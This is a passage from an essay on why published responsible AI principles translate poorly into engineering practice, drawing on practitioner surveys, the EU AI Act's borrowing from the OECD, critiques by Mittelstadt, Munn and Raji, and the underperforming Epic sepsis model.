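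In the same review, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 describe guidance or tools as too abstract to apply. Developers can also misuse the tools they adopt. In one study, they ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then defended the model with the ones they had picked. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), which includes a study on autonomous driving, found that practitioners consider ethics important but don't account for it in their work.

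Deng and colleagues are well placed to judge this literature, although five of the nine work at Microsoft, one of the companies such studies examine. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, so the trend may not hold in China, Japan or India.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, about how they use generative AI responsibly. About 80% had taken at least one step to do so. The most common was protecting private data, at 47%. Thirty percent had tested for bias and 25% had audited a tool. Only 14%, or 43 people, had done adversarial testing or red-teaming, the practice on the list closest to a robustness test.

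That 14% is not the share of companies that test, because some respondents only use generative AI at work and don't build products with it, and others may have colleagues who run the tests. But relying on colleagues is risky. If every team assumes that another has tested a product, nobody tests it. In separate interviews with 25 product managers, one assumed that other teams had already approved a tool as responsible, since so many of them had to review a product before its release.

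Smith and colleagues also found that people whose employers had responsible AI principles were more likely to report each practice, with odds 1.8 to 7.1 times as high. Company policies on generative AI, which prescribe specific actions, were more strongly linked to adversarial testing, at 14.4 times the odds. These increases in odds are larger than the increases in the share of people reporting a practice. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, 14.4 times the odds would mean that 43% of people with one did, which is less than nine times the share.

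This is the most direct evidence that written commitments and testing occur together, but it doesn't show that the commitments cause the testing. A chief executive who worries about safety might both publish principles and pay for a red team. The same respondents reported both the policies and the practices, and people who know about one may be more likely to know about the other.

### What outsiders have checked

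Nearly all these figures come from people describing their own work. In the review by Deng and colleagues, only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Even researchers using this method may see that a team ran a test without knowing whether the test was any good.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published something than whether it follows a principle. A New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits. The missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The exercise shows how little outsiders can learn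 even when the law requires publication, and a voluntary principle on robustness usually gives them nothing to look for.

### Influence on law and purchasing

Principles can also affect developers who have never read them, if legislators or customers copy them. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques. On 8 November 2023 the OECD revised its own definition, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. EU legislators reached a political agreement on the Act a month later. The Act's final definition shares 30 consecutive words with the OECD's.

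The definition helps decide whether the law applies to a product, so this borrowing has consequences. But the influence probably ran both ways, since most EU countries belong to the OECD and their officials could argue for the same wording in both places. A definition also differs from a principle, because it determines who has duties but doesn't require anyone to make a system robust.

The EU guidelines are a better example for robustness, because the Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from them. A supplier that has ignored the guidelines since 2019 will therefore have to meet a legal version of their robustness requirement from December 2027.

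Elsewhere, principles have led to law less reliably. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails and then dropped them, and Canada's bill lapsed. The OECD concluded in 2024 that its Recommendation was "a significant and useful international reference in national AI policymaking", but this is a self-assessment and concerns governments, not products.

Customers can act faster than legislators. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2024 and 2025 describe leading companies that apply responsible AI criteria when they buy products. In other studies, teams got more support for making their systems explainable once customers asked for it. A buyer can also replace the word "robust" with a contract term that the supplier must test for to win the sale, such as accuracy falling by no more than three points on images from the buyer's own cameras.

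Laws seem to influence practitioners more than principles do. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' concerns. The GDPR has given privacy strong legal backing in Europe since 2018, and many European participants traced their awareness of responsible AI to it. Protecting private data was also the most common practice in the survey by Smith and colleagues, though this may be partly because it costs less than red-teaming. But principles can have some effect by themselves. In one study, Australian practitioners said the government's voluntary principles had shaped their awareness.

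### The comparison with medicine

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put it first. The profession has long-established norms and tested ways to apply its principles to particular cases. A doctor who violates those norms can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. A software developer normally needs no licence and works for an employer whose interests may conflict with the users'.

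The evidence mostly supports this. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the 2018 experiment knew that the ACM had a code, whereas few doctors could be unaware that their profession has one. Mittelstadt also co-wrote the product manager survey, in which one manager described promotions as closely tied to shipping products. Someone who follows the company's principles by delaying a release to test it may therefore harm their own career.

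But Mittelstadt's argument applies best to principles that stand alone, as his paper's title indicates. A company that makes AI for hospitals must already obey medical device law, which gives it duties to patients whether or not its engineers belong to a profession. Other institutions can also serve some of a profession's functions. Smith and colleagues cite a study of German start-ups in which ethical practices took hold because the companies already had a tradition of making decisions as a group.

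Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offer five explanations for the gap between principles and practice: AI's effects are complex, responsibility is spread over many people, engineers and social scientists approach problems differently, there are too many tools to choose from, and organisations have unhelpful procedures and norms. An earlier review had found 106 tools and methods, few of them well tested. Another questionnaire could widen the gap if developers already have too many tools to choose from.

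The wording of the principles may also limit their effect on developers. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025), a linguistic analysis of AI ethics guidelines, examines how the guidelines play down or omit the person who should act. The OECD's robustness clause, for example, assigns no responsibility, so a developer can agree with it fully and still reasonably believe that someone else should carry it out.

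### Are principles useless?

Luke Munn, a media researcher, goes further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). Munn calls AI principles meaningless because they are too vague to rule anything out, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because violating them has no consequences. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction that uses up money and effort, and recommends paying more attention to accuracy, auditing and wider systems of oppression.

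Many studies have found guidance too abstract, which supports the first charge, and the lack of staff and time for responsible AI work supports the second. The third was true of most sets when Munn wrote and still is. But "useless" is too strong for texts that supplied requirements in the AI Act. Whether principles are a distraction is harder to judge, because nobody has measured what the people who wrote them would have done instead.

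Principles also give people inside and outside a company something to cite. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would align with its new AI principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor. Still, employees who objected to military work could cite Google's published ban on weapons to their managers until the company dropped it in 2025.

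This example fits Schiff and colleagues' view that a company is a group of competing coalitions rather than a single actor with one motive. The marketing department may want principles to improve the company's image, while an engineer may use the same text to argue for another month of testing. Critics who call principles "ethics washing" may be right about the marketing department's motive but underestimate the engineer's.

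Published promises can have legal consequences too, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Investigators could disprove a specific statement such as "We test every release on low-light images", but not a vague one such as "We value robustness".

### Whether the system works at all

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues object that debates about AI ethics often assume the systems work. They collected cases of products that attempted impossible tasks, had basic engineering faults, failed once people used them, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. If a hiring tool can't predict who will do a job well, making it equally accurate for men and women doesn't make it worth using. Raji and colleagues therefore want regulators and buyers to demand evidence that a product works, partly through existing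 consumer protection and product liability law.

A widely used American hospital program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without such evidence. Its developer, Epic, had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 for how well the program ranked patients with sepsis above those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of sepsis cases. A fairness audit could still have passed the program if it missed the same share of cases in every ethnic group.

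Nearly all principle sets include reliability, safety or robustness, but when a set lists eight principles as equals, a hospital can't tell from it that checking whether an alarm works should come first. Even so, practitioners often start with whether a system works. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), interviewers asked people who build products on existing models about "AI safety", and the developers talked about concrete failures such as false statements, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable output.

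AI models have become far more capable since 2022, so fewer products fail completely at the task they advertise. That may make the remaining failures harder to notice, because a buyer who has seen a model write excellent software may not check whether it can count the pills in a photograph. Evidence that a product works also doesn't show that anyone should use it. Software that identifies peaceful protesters, for example, could pass the test Raji and colleagues propose.
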